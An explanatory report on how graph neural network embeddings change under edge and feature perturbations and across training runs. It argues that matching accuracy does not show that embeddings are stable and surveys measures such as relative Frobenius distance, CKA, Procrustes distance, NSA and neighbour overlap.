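# Robustness of Graph Neural Network Embeddings Under Perturbation, Beyond Accuracy

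## What is a graph neural network embedding, and what can disturb it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as papers, people or atoms, and the edges that join them. For every node, the network computes a vector called the node's embedding, often with dozens or hundreds of entries. A final step uses the embedding to make a prediction, such as the subject area of a paper. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) traces GNNs to two papers from 2005 and 2009. Today chemists apply GNNs to molecules, banks apply them to transactions, and online platforms apply them to friendships between their users.

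Real graphs contain mistakes. Links go missing, spammers add false ones, and records have wrong attributes. Most research on the robustness of GNNs tests whether predictions withstand this kind of damage. But a prediction is coarse, perhaps one label out of seven, so the vector it is computed from can change a lot, or lose information it used to encode, while the label stays the same.

### From a graph to a vector

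Take four papers. A and B are about neural networks, C and D about databases. A cites B and C, and D cites C. If we ignore who cites whom, the graph has three edges: A–B, A–C and C–D. The adjacency matrix $S$ holds a 1 wherever two papers share an edge, and the feature matrix $X$ holds one row of attributes per paper. In real citation datasets each row marks which of several hundred or several thousand words occur in the document. Two words will do here, "neuron" and "query":

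$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A GNN works by message passing. Each node collects its neighbours' vectors, boils them down to one, and merges the result with its own vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one round, or layer, of this as

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big)$$

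where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its row of $X$. After $k$ layers a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps. Paper A takes in B and C after one layer and D after two, although A and D share no edge.

### Four ways to combine neighbours

The common architectures differ mainly in their aggregation scheme, the rule by which a node combines its neighbours' vectors. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN). For a single node its rule is

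$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\Big)$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because every node also counts as its own neighbour. The result is roughly an average in which well-connected neighbours count for less. If we leave out $W$ and $\sigma$, the weights for paper A are 1/3 for itself, 0.41 for B and 1/3 for C, and its new vector is (0.74, 0.33).

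GraphSAGE came from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, who wanted to embed nodes that the model had never met in training. In its mean version,

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\big[\,h_v^{(k-1)}\,\|\,\mathrm{mean}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal S(v)\}\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal S(v)$ is a random draw of neighbours of fixed size and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. The model then rescales the result to length one. The node's own vector therefore stays beside the neighbours' mean and does not blend into it. Hamilton and colleagues used two layers, with draws of 25 and 10 neighbours. Before weights and rescaling, paper A gets (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) if the draw includes both neighbours. With a draw of one neighbour it gets (1, 0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0, 1) depending on luck, though nobody has touched the graph.

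The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković and colleagues learns how much each neighbour should count:

$$\alpha_{vu}=\mathrm{softmax}_u\Big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top[Wh_v\,\|\,Wh_u]\big)\Big),\qquad h_v'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\alpha_{vu}Wh_u\Big)$$

A trained vector $a$ scores each pair of nodes, LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight $\alpha_{vu}$ is the attention mass that $v$ places on $u$. If the trained model scores C low, the weights for paper A might be 0.45 on itself, 0.45 on B and 0.10 on C, which gives a weighted average of (0.9, 0.1). Since the weights depend on the vectors, a change in the graph can alter both the vectors a node averages and the weight of each.

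Xu and colleagues proposed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the neighbours up:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that the designer fixes or the model learns. With $\epsilon=0$ and no MLP, paper A ends up at (2, 1). The design uses a sum because it keeps information that a mean discards. A node with one "neuron" neighbour and one "query" neighbour has the same neighbourhood mean as a node with fifty of each, but a different sum. More elaborate schemes exist, but according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use. The drawback is that a false neighbour enters a sum at full strength, whereas a mean dilutes it.

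### The embedding and the classifier head

A node's embedding is its vector $h_v$ from the final layer. Xu and colleagues write the node's label as $y_v=f(h_v)$, where $f$ is the classifier head. For a task about whole graphs, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, the model first pools the node vectors into one, for instance by adding them.

The boundary is not always where one would look for it. Kipf and Welling's two-layer model is

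$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A XW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-connections and degree weighting. The second graph convolution is also the classifier. The embedding is therefore the hidden layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A XW^{(0)})$, and the head averages over neighbours a second time. Cutting an edge disturbs such a model twice, once in the embedding and once in the head. In the GCN that Raj and Mileo (2026), in *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers*, describe, a softmax classifier follows the last graph layer, and there the damage reaches the head only through the embedding. A comparison of "GCN embeddings" across studies has to start with which layer each study took.

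### Drift, retraining variation and loss of meaning

People who call embeddings unstable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Drift is how far the embeddings move when the input changes and the trained model does not. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, define it for a change of edges as

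$$\Delta_\Phi(S,\hat S;X)=\|\Phi(S,X)-\Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained network, $S$ and $\hat S$ are the adjacency matrices before and after, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all nodes and entries. Features and weights are the same on both sides, and inference is deterministic. GraphSAGE meets that last condition only if the experimenter fixes the random draws.

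Suppose someone deletes the edge A–C, and the model is the bare GIN from above. After one layer, A moves from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and C from (1, 2) to (0, 2), while B and D do not change, so the drift is $\sqrt2\approx1.4$. After two layers, all four papers have moved and the drift is $\sqrt{22}\approx4.7$, nearly half the norm of the original embeddings. Drift measures only distance, so a large drift is not necessarily bad. Here, a head that picks the larger entry still gives every paper its old label, and the change even looks like an improvement, since the deleted edge joined two different subjects.

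Retraining variation is the difference between embeddings from two training runs that use different random seeds but are otherwise identical. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance choices. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) compared repeated runs of five embedding algorithms on the same graph with the same settings, and found that classifiers trained on different runs often predicted different classes for an individual node. Some of the variation in the vectors is harmless. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the training objective of many older methods ignores rotation, and rotating all the vectors together can change every coordinate without changing the distances between nodes. They write that such an embedding space "can drift during re-training", but this report calls that retraining variation, not drift.

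An embedding loses meaning when it stops encoding a property that it seemed to encode, such as the topic of a paper. To look for this, Raj and Mileo linked neurons in each layer that tend to be active on the same nodes, then checked whether the resulting groups matched classes. One group might respond to machine-learning papers, for example, and another to data mining. When they varied the network's depth from one to four layers, accuracy sometimes rose while the match between groups and classes got worse. They suspect that in those cases the model was right for the wrong reasons. The experiment shows that accuracy and meaning can diverge, but it doesn't show that noisy edges cause this, because it changed the depth of the network and not the graph. Single neurons are also an unreliable guide to meaning, because rotating the embedding would change what each neuron responds to without losing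 any information.

### Damage before training and damage after it

Research on attacks classifies perturbations by when they occur. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while a poisoning attack changes it before training. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) distinguishes the two by how they are evaluated, with evasion tested on the already trained model and poisoning on a retrained one. The distinction applies equally to accidental noise.

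For accuracy, poisoning is the graver threat. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) concentrates on it for that reason, and on changes to edges in particular, which earlier work found more effective than changes to features. For embeddings, poisoning is also much harder to interpret. Write $\Phi$ for the model trained on the clean graph $S$ and $\Phi'$ for the one trained on the damaged graph $\hat S$. The total change splits into two parts:

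$$\Phi'(\hat S)-\Phi(S)=\underbrace{\Phi(\hat S)-\Phi(S)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\Phi'(\hat S)-\Phi(\hat S)}_{\text{new weights}}$$

The "new weights" part includes both what the model learned from bad data and retraining variation, which would have appeared even if the two graphs had been identical. Reusing the same seed does not reliably remove this variation, since training on different data can turn the same starting weights into quite different final weights. A careful study would train several models on each graph and test whether clean models differ more from poisoned models than from each other.

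Retraining can also hide fragility. *G-NAC* (2026), a paper on a graph-based clustering method, reports no statistically detectable loss overall when up to half of each node's neighbour slots were deleted, but substantial damage when the same slots pointed to false neighbours. The method was retrained after every corruption, and the paper says that the result describes the fitting procedure. The result does not show how a deployed model would perform if it lost half its edges.

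### Homophily and the usual test graphs

On graphs with high homophily, where linked nodes tend to share a label, it makes sense that false links hurt more than missing ones. After a link is deleted, a node's remaining neighbours still mostly share its label, whereas a randomly added neighbour probably has a different one. Kipf and Welling noted that earlier methods had built the assumption of homophily into their training objective, and warned that edges need not encode similarity. Their own model drops the explicit assumption, but averaging over neighbours still helps most when linked nodes share a label.

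*Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) sets out the usual definitions. Edge homophily $h_{edge}$ is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 2/3 for the four papers. Node homophily takes that share for each node's own neighbours and averages over nodes, which gives 3/4. Neither compares well across datasets: if one class holds 90% of all edge endpoints and another the rest, random wiring alone yields an edge homophily of 0.82. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) therefore recommends adjusted homophily, which subtracts what chance would produce:

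$$h_{adj}=\frac{h_{edge}-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}$$

with $\bar p(k)$ the share of edge endpoints that fall on class $k$. For the four papers this is only 1/3.

Much of the evidence on embedding robustness comes from a few graphs. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks where each paper's label is its subject. In Amazon Computers, nodes are products, edges connect products that customers often buy together, features are words from reviews, and labels are product categories. The figures below come from *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), with its edge counts halved because it lists each edge in both directions.

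| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 |

Papers report different counts for the same datasets. Kipf and Welling give Cora 5,429 edges; the smaller count probably comes from removing duplicates, as *GraphMaker* (2023) describes. Robustness studies often keep only the largest connected component of each graph, so *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) lists Cora with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Density matters more than these discrepancies. The average Cora paper has 3.9 neighbours and the average Amazon product has almost 36, so losing one edge removes about a quarter of the paper's neighbours but under 3% of the product's.

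MUTAG differs from the other datasets in that the model labels whole graphs. It contains 188 small molecules, with 17.9 atoms on average, divided into two classes by whether the compound causes mutations. Xu and colleagues mention that a validation set for MUTAG holds just 18 molecules, so a single changed prediction shifts accuracy by more than five percentage points.

### Who uses embeddings without the classifier

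Many systems use the embeddings without the classifier head. Hamilton and colleagues already envisaged one team supplying embeddings to others "as a service", for purposes not known in advance. Using embeddings directly is now ordinary practice in recommendation. *RankGraph-2* (2026), from Meta, covers retrieval by similarity, in which the system finds users whose embeddings are close to yours and suggests what they liked. Its predecessor *RankGraph* (2025) also clusters similar users and items, and feeds the embeddings to other models. The model in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) computes every user's embedding offline and scores a possible friendship by the inner product of the two users' embeddings.

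An inner product can change whenever either vector moves, even if the movement is too small to cross a classifier's decision boundary. If noise lengthens one user's vector, that user's scores with everyone else change. And if half of the stored vectors come from last month's model and half from a retrained one, the scores between the two halves may be meaningless, however well each model classifies. Clustering is vulnerable in a similar way. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline as learning embeddings and then grouping nodes by them, so it compares the groups before and after perturbation.

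The same goes for transfer, where a team trains a representation once and adapts it to new graphs and tasks. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the whole field as moving in this direction and warn that performance on clean data does not reveal the risks of deployment. Their benchmark covers twelve methods on twenty-five datasets. Yet its corruption test still measures the accuracy that remains after adding noise to features or deleting up to half of the edges. That number is of little use to someone who relies on nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

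## Why does matching accuracy not show that embeddings are stable?

Accuracy is the share of nodes whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. It doesn't change when embeddings move but the predicted labels stay the same. It can also stay the same when many predicted labels change, because correct predictions gained on some nodes can offset those lost on others.

### Movement that leaves the label alone

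Most classifier heads end in a linear layer, which gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h+b_c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose that class is $y$, and a perturbation moves the embedding from $h$ to $h+\delta$. The node keeps its label as long as, for every other class $c$,

$$\underbrace{(w_y-w_c)^\top h+b_y-b_c}_{\text{margin over }c}\;+\;\underbrace{(w_y-w_c)^\top\delta}_{\text{effect of the move}}\;>\;0$$

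The margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of $c$. Dividing it by the length of $w_y-w_c$ gives the embedding's distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the two scores are equal. An embedding keeps its label if it moves, in any direction, by less than the distance to its nearest boundary.

An embedding can move in some directions without affecting the prediction. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to every difference $w_y-w_c$, the second term is zero however long $\delta$ is. The softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they don't change either, and checking the model's confidence or loss would not detect the move.

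Suppose embeddings have two entries, and the head predicts class A when the first entry is positive. If noise moves a node from (2, 1) to (0.1, −4), the prediction is still A, but the vector has moved 5.35 units, more than twice its original length. The margin has fallen from 2 to 0.1, so a further push of just over 0.1 would flip the label. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways, is about −0.42. The smaller margin would show up as lower confidence, but the change in the second entry, which accounts for most of the distance, would not.

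Embeddings can change in many directions without changing the prediction. With seven classes, as on Cora, there are at most six independent differences between class vectors, so an embedding with 64 entries has at least 58 independent directions that don't affect the prediction. The same holds for the GCN of Kipf and Welling, whose head averages over neighbours, because it multiplies every neighbour's vector by the same weight matrix. However, this count only shows which changes are possible, and a particular perturbation may well move embeddings mostly in directions that do affect the scores.

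When classes outnumber the embedding's entries, there may be no ignored directions, but the embeddings can still differ. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give almost the same probabilities even when no linear transformation turns one set of embeddings into the other. Their construction rearranges the clusters of embeddings, one per class, and rearranges the head's class vectors to match. If those vectors are long, nearly all the probability goes to one class, so which classes are next to each other hardly affects the output. As the vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the divergence between the two models' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation of the embeddings, which is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other, stayed at about 0.001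 or lower.

Something similar happened in practice when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This example shows that similar overall performance can hide a difference, but not that near-identical predictions can, because the two runs' probabilities were not especially close.

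### Errors that cancel

Suppose two models each label ten papers. The first gets papers 1 and 2 wrong, and the second gets papers 9 and 10 wrong. Both score 80%, yet they give different labels to four of the ten papers.

The same arithmetic applies to one model before and after a perturbation. Let $\ell$ be the share of nodes that go from right to wrong, $g$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $w$ the share that swap one wrong label for another. Then

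$$\text{change in accuracy}=g-\ell,\qquad \text{share of labels changed}=g+\ell+w$$

If noise changes 5% of the predictions from correct to wrong and another 5% from wrong to correct, accuracy stays the same even though at least 10% of the predicted labels have changed.

Accuracy does set limits. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share $d$ of nodes on which they disagree satisfies

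$$|e_1-e_2|\;\le\;d\;\le\;\min(1,\,e_1+e_2)$$

Two models that are each 80% accurate can differ in their predicted labels on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the nodes. At 95% accuracy, they can differ on at most 10%. Very high accuracy therefore limits disagreement over labels, but it doesn't limit how far the embeddings have moved.

### How often equally accurate models disagree

Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, a term that *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) traces to Leo Breiman in 2001. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) seem to have been the first to measure such disagreement systematically in supervised GNNs, in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on seven datasets, 50 times each. They changed only the initial weights between runs, though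 the graphics hardware also introduced small differences. They then compared pairs of runs on nodes outside the training set. Four of their datasets are below; WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Nodes on which two runs disagree (%) | One run's errors that get another label in the other run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | GCN | 69.1 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
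| CiteSeer | GAT | 69.0 | 10.3 | 21.8 |
| PubMed | GCN | 76.8 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| PubMed | GAT | 75.7 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Amazon Computers | GCN | 81.0 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| Amazon Computers | GAT | 80.9 | 9.0 | 27.9 |
| WikiCS | GCN | 79.4 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| WikiCS | GAT | 79.6 | 3.7 | 11.5 |

On Amazon Computers, two GCNs that differ only in their starting weights give different labels to more than a thousand products. The GCN is more accurate there than on PubMed, but its labels differ between runs four times as often. On WikiCS, its accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two runs give different labels to 3.3% of the articles.

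Klabunde and Lemmerich also found that the predicted probabilities differ little between runs, by a mean of 2.4 percentage points for the GCN on Amazon Computers. The mean is small partly because it is taken over ten classes, most of which have little probability to begin with. Summed over all ten, the differences amount to about 12 points of probability moving from some classes to others for a typical product.

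Disagreement between runs usually fell as accuracy rose, for example when the models had more labelled nodes to learn from. Central nodes tended to get the same label from run to run, mostly because the models classified them more accurately. Klabunde and Lemmerich conclude that the goals of raising accuracy and reducing disagreement almost always align. The exceptions matter when choosing between equally accurate models. Wider networks disagreed less even where their error rate was no lower. More dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually increased disagreement regardless of how the error rate changed. On Physics, a co-authorship network, going from two layers to six almost quadrupled disagreement with little loss of accuracy.

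These numbers describe labels, and each run trains its own head, so a changed label can come from the embedding, the head or both. *Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs* (Morris, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured embeddings over 30 seeds and found that they vary from seed to seed.

### Same accuracy, different nodes

We can also compare architectures. *Draw a Portrait of Your Graph Data* (Zhao, Biswas and Khosla, 2026) introduced NodePro, which profiles a model node by node. It takes 80 snapshots of the model during training and records the probability that each snapshot gives to a node's true class. A node is "easy" if this probability averages at least 0.75, and "hard" if it averages at most 0.25. Easy and hard nodes must also have more decisive probabilities than the median node. All other nodes are "ambiguous".

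On Cora's standard split, GAT and GraphSAGE both reached an accuracy of 0.780. Of the 2,708 papers, GraphSAGE had 1,296 easy and 57 hard ones, while GAT had 115 easy and 223 hard. The median rule allows at most half of the papers to be easy or hard, and GraphSAGE is right at that limit. GAT could match its accuracy with so few easy papers because the correct class can win among seven with a probability of only 0.4. Zhao and colleagues report that GAT struggled particularly with papers whose words and neighbours were unusual for their subject, whereas GraphSAGE learned some of them.

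The counts cover all papers, including those used for training, and describe the whole course of training, so they don't show how many test papers one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Part of the gap may just be that GAT is less confident overall. But the counts do show that models with identical accuracy can have very different margins, and less drift is enough to change the labels of the model with thin margins.

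Two models can predict the same labels even if their embeddings would drift by different amounts when the graph changes. In another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, they trained and tested on all of Cora's nodes at once. GraphSAGE and a plain neural network that ignores the edges both scored 100%, so the two models agreed on every label. If every edge were then deleted, the plain network's embeddings would not change, but GraphSAGE's would almost certainly move, since each is partly an average over neighbours.

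*On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (Yeom and Lee, 2025) compares both errors and embeddings. A graph metanetwork is a GNN whose input is the weights of another neural network, arranged as a graph. Here, each input network encoded one image, which the metanetwork had to classify. Yeom and Lee trained ordinary image classifiers only until they matched the metanetworks' accuracy. On 35% of CIFAR-10 test images, either the metanetwork or the image classifier was right, but not both. For two different kinds of image classifier, the figure was 14.5%. The embeddings of metanetworks and image classifiers also differed more. Across three datasets, their similarity was between 0.38 and 0.49 on a score with a maximum of 1, while the two kinds of image classifier scored at least 0.94. Some difference is expected because metanetworks work from weights and image classifiers from pixels,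 but its size could not be inferred from the matching accuracy.

### When only the predictions matter

Correct predictions are enough when the embeddings serve one fixed task, through one classification head that nobody retrains, and the margins are wide. Movement in directions the head ignores then has no effect on the predictions, and movement in other directions changes a prediction only when it is large enough to cross the decision boundary.

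Aboussalah and Ed-dib (2025), in *Are GNNs doomed by the topology of their input graph?*, give an example with wide margins. They generated artificial graphs with two classes of nodes, deleted up to a fifth of the edges without changing which nodes were within a few steps of each other, and trained one GCN on each version. In graphs of 50 to 3,000 nodes, the two GCNs disagreed on at most 0.69% of nodes on average. But the task was so easy that a model could have separated the classes without any edges. Each node had 1,024 features, and the class averages were one standard deviation apart in every feature, which puts the class centres 32 standard deviations apart.

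*Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) tested GCNs on two real graphs, Cora and PubMed, and found much lower accuracy among borderline nodes than among test nodes as a whole. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews research that found equally accurate models also disagree most near decision boundaries. Its example is a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. Even if the applicant cares only about the prediction, accuracy doesn't show whether theirs depends on which model was used.

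The reply also fails when a second task uses the same embeddings. In the two-entry example, another team might train a head that uses the sign of the second entry. When the node moves from (2, 1) to (0.1, −4), the first team's prediction stays the same but the second team's flips. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) reports a case of this in bird images, where a model trained to copy another's predictions matched its accuracy on species but lost almost all the information about attributes such as crest colour. Some systems have no head and compare embeddings directly. If a recommender scores the node by its inner product with a user at (1, 1), the score falls from 3 to −3.9, and a good match becomes a bad one.

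Errors don't prove that an embedding has failed, either. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, studied nodes with an unusual share of same-class neighbours, which GNNs often misclassify. They froze the part of each model that uses the graph and retrained only the head, using an objective that gave more weight to groups the model handled badly. In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with statistically significant results, the new head achieved more than 70% of the improvement from retraining the whole model, and in eight a new final linear layer was enough. Much of the information was already in the embeddings, but the original head had not used it. When noise lowers a model's accuracy, it is therefore worth fitting a new head to the same embeddings before concluding that the noise damaged them.

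## How is a change in embeddings measured?

Labels don't measure how far embeddings have moved, so we have to compare the vectors themselves. Let the matrix $Z$ hold the embeddings of $n$ nodes, one per row, and let $Z'$ hold the embeddings of the same nodes after a perturbation or from another training run. A representational similarity measure turns the two matrices into a single score. Dozens of these measures exist, and they differ mainly in which changes don't affect the score. The right choice depends first on whether the two matrices come from one trained model or from two.

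### Distance within one trained model

In a fixed model, plain distance is a sensible measure of drift. The same weights produce each entry of the embedding before and after the perturbation, and the same head uses it, so a change in an entry is a real change. Dividing the drift by the norm of the original embeddings makes it easier to compare graphs and models of different sizes. The result is the relative Frobenius distance:

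$$d_F(Z,Z')=\frac{\|Z-Z'\|_F}{\|Z\|_F}$$

The bare one-layer GIN from earlier gave the four papers the embeddings A = (2, 1), B = (2, 0), C = (1, 2) and D = (0, 2). Deleting the edge A–C moved A to (2, 0) and C to (0, 2). Dividing the drift, $\sqrt2$, by the norm of $Z$, $\sqrt{18}$, gives a relative distance of 0.33. This division can mislead, because if every entry were larger by 10, the same movement would give a relative distance of only 0.04, although the distances between the papers would be unchanged.

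Cosine similarity per node compares only the directions of the old and new vectors:

$$\cos_v=\frac{z_v^\top z_v'}{\|z_v\|\,\|z_v'\|}$$

After the deletion, the cosine similarity is 0.89 for A and C and 1 for B and D. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity, so this measure suits systems that compare embeddings by angle. Distance is the safer choice for a recommender that uses inner products, because inner products also depend on length.

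### Why two training runs need a different measure

Ordinary training doesn't fix the axes of the embedding space. If we apply the same rotation $Q$ to the embeddings and the head's class vectors, every score stays the same, because $(Qh)^\top(Qw_c)=h^\top w_c$. Two runs can therefore learn the same arrangement of nodes in different orientations. A final ReLU rules out most rotations because it allows no negative entries, but the order of the entries is still arbitrary.

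Suppose a second run gives the four papers the same embeddings rotated by 90 degrees: A = (−1, 2), B = (0, 2), C = (−2, 1) and D = (−2, 0). The distance between any two papers is unchanged, so A and B are still each other's nearest neighbours, and so are C and D. But each vector is now at right angles to its original, so the cosine similarity is 0 for every paper and the relative Frobenius distance is 1.41. By these two scores, the runs have little in common. The Procrustes distance is 0, because rotating the new embeddings back makes them match the old ones exactly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends only on how the nodes lie relative to each other, is 1, its maximum.

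The same rotation inside one fixed model would do serious damage. A head that picks the larger entry would give A and B the first label before the rotation and the second label after it, but CKA would still be 1 and the Procrustes distance still 0. Measures that are invariant to rotation therefore cannot replace plain distance for measuring drift.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure as invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. The usual groups are reorderings of the entries, rotations and reflections, uniform scaling, shifts by a constant vector, and invertible linear transformations, with or without a shift.

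Researchers disagree about which transformations of the embeddings a measure should ignore. The canonical correlations that Nielsen and colleagues used do not change under any invertible linear transformation. The argument for ignoring these transformations is that a later linear layer could undo them. The survey cites the objection that once embeddings have more entries than there are nodes, all embeddings of full rank count as equivalent. Ignoring them can also cause practical problems for graph embeddings, because stretching one axis can change which nodes are close together, and a nearest-neighbour search has no later layer to undo the stretch.

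### Measures that do not depend on orientation

The orthogonal Procrustes distance finds the best rotation or reflection and measures what is left:

$$d_P(Z,Z')=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|ZQ-Z'\|_F$$

The best $Q$ is exactly $UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Z^\top Z'$. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026) uses the same alignment but then averages the cosine similarities per node. Shifts and changes of scale still count towards the Procrustes distance, unless we first centre each column on zero and rescale both matrices to norm one.

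CKA avoids the alignment by comparing relations between nodes. Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,Z')=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F},\qquad K=HZZ^\top H,\quad L=HZ'Z'^\top H$$

where $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts the mean and $\langle K,L\rangle_F$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general version, in which other similarity functions replace the inner product. Rotation cancels out, because $(ZQ)(ZQ)^\top=ZZ^\top$. *POUR* (2025) proves invariance to rotation and uniform scaling, and the centring adds invariance to shifts. The edge deletion gives a CKA of 0.90.

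CKA is unreliable for small samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices when each vector has far more entries than there are samples. For $n$ vectors of Gaussian noise with $p$ entries each, the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 64 entries, that is 0.06 for 1,000 vectors, the number of test papers in Cora, but 0.78 for 18, the number of molecules in a MUTAG validation set. A debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects this.

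A few directions with high variance can also dominate CKA. *Normalized Space Alignment* tested this on an image classifier by deleting a layer's principal components, starting with the lowest-variance ones. On average, 99% of the components had to be deleted before the change in CKA exceeded the difference between two training runs. The threshold was 96% for Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) and 90% for Normalized Space Alignment (NSA), the measure the paper introduces.

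NSA compares distances between nodes directly:

$$\mathrm{NSA}(Z,Z')=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|}{\max_k\|z_k\|}-\frac{\|z'_i-z'_j\|}{\max_k\|z'_k\|}\right|$$

A score of 0 means that all relative distances agree. Averaging over $j$ alone gives a separate score for each node. The paper proves that the score is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. It also defines a local variant based on nearest neighbours, but its attack experiments use the global formula.

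Shifting the embeddings affects NSA unless we centre them first, because the denominators measure distance from the origin. In one example, the paper gives an NSA of 0 for the point sets {(1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1)} and {(1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1)}. The formula yields 0 after centring, but 0.28 without it.

Neighbour overlap is closer to how many systems use embeddings. For each node, take its $k$ nearest neighbours in both matrices and compute the Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

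$$J_v=\frac{|N_Z^k(v)\cap N_{Z'}^k(v)|}{|N_Z^k(v)\cup N_{Z'}^k(v)|}$$

If neighbours are chosen by cosine similarity, the Jaccard similarity between a node's old and new neighbours does not change under rotation or scaling. With Euclidean distance, it doesn't change under shifts either. Replacing one of ten neighbours lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82, rather than 0.9. Schumacher and colleagues also use a softer variant, second-order cosine similarity, which compares how similar a node is to its old and new neighbours. In their experiments, it was often close to 1 where the Jaccard similarity was not, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

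RTD looks for clusters and loops that exist in one set of embeddings but not in the other. Imagine linking points in order of distance, so that clusters gradually merge. RTD records where merging happens at different distances in the two sets, and does the same for loops. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, keep only the clusters, which makes the calculation short:

$$\mathrm{RTDL}(Z,Z')=\mathrm{MST}(D)-\mathrm{MST}(\min(D,D'))$$

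$D$ and $D'$ hold the distances between all pairs of nodes, each divided by its own 0.9 quantile, and the minimum applies entry by entry. MST is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every node. Rotation, shifts and uniform scaling leave the result unchanged.

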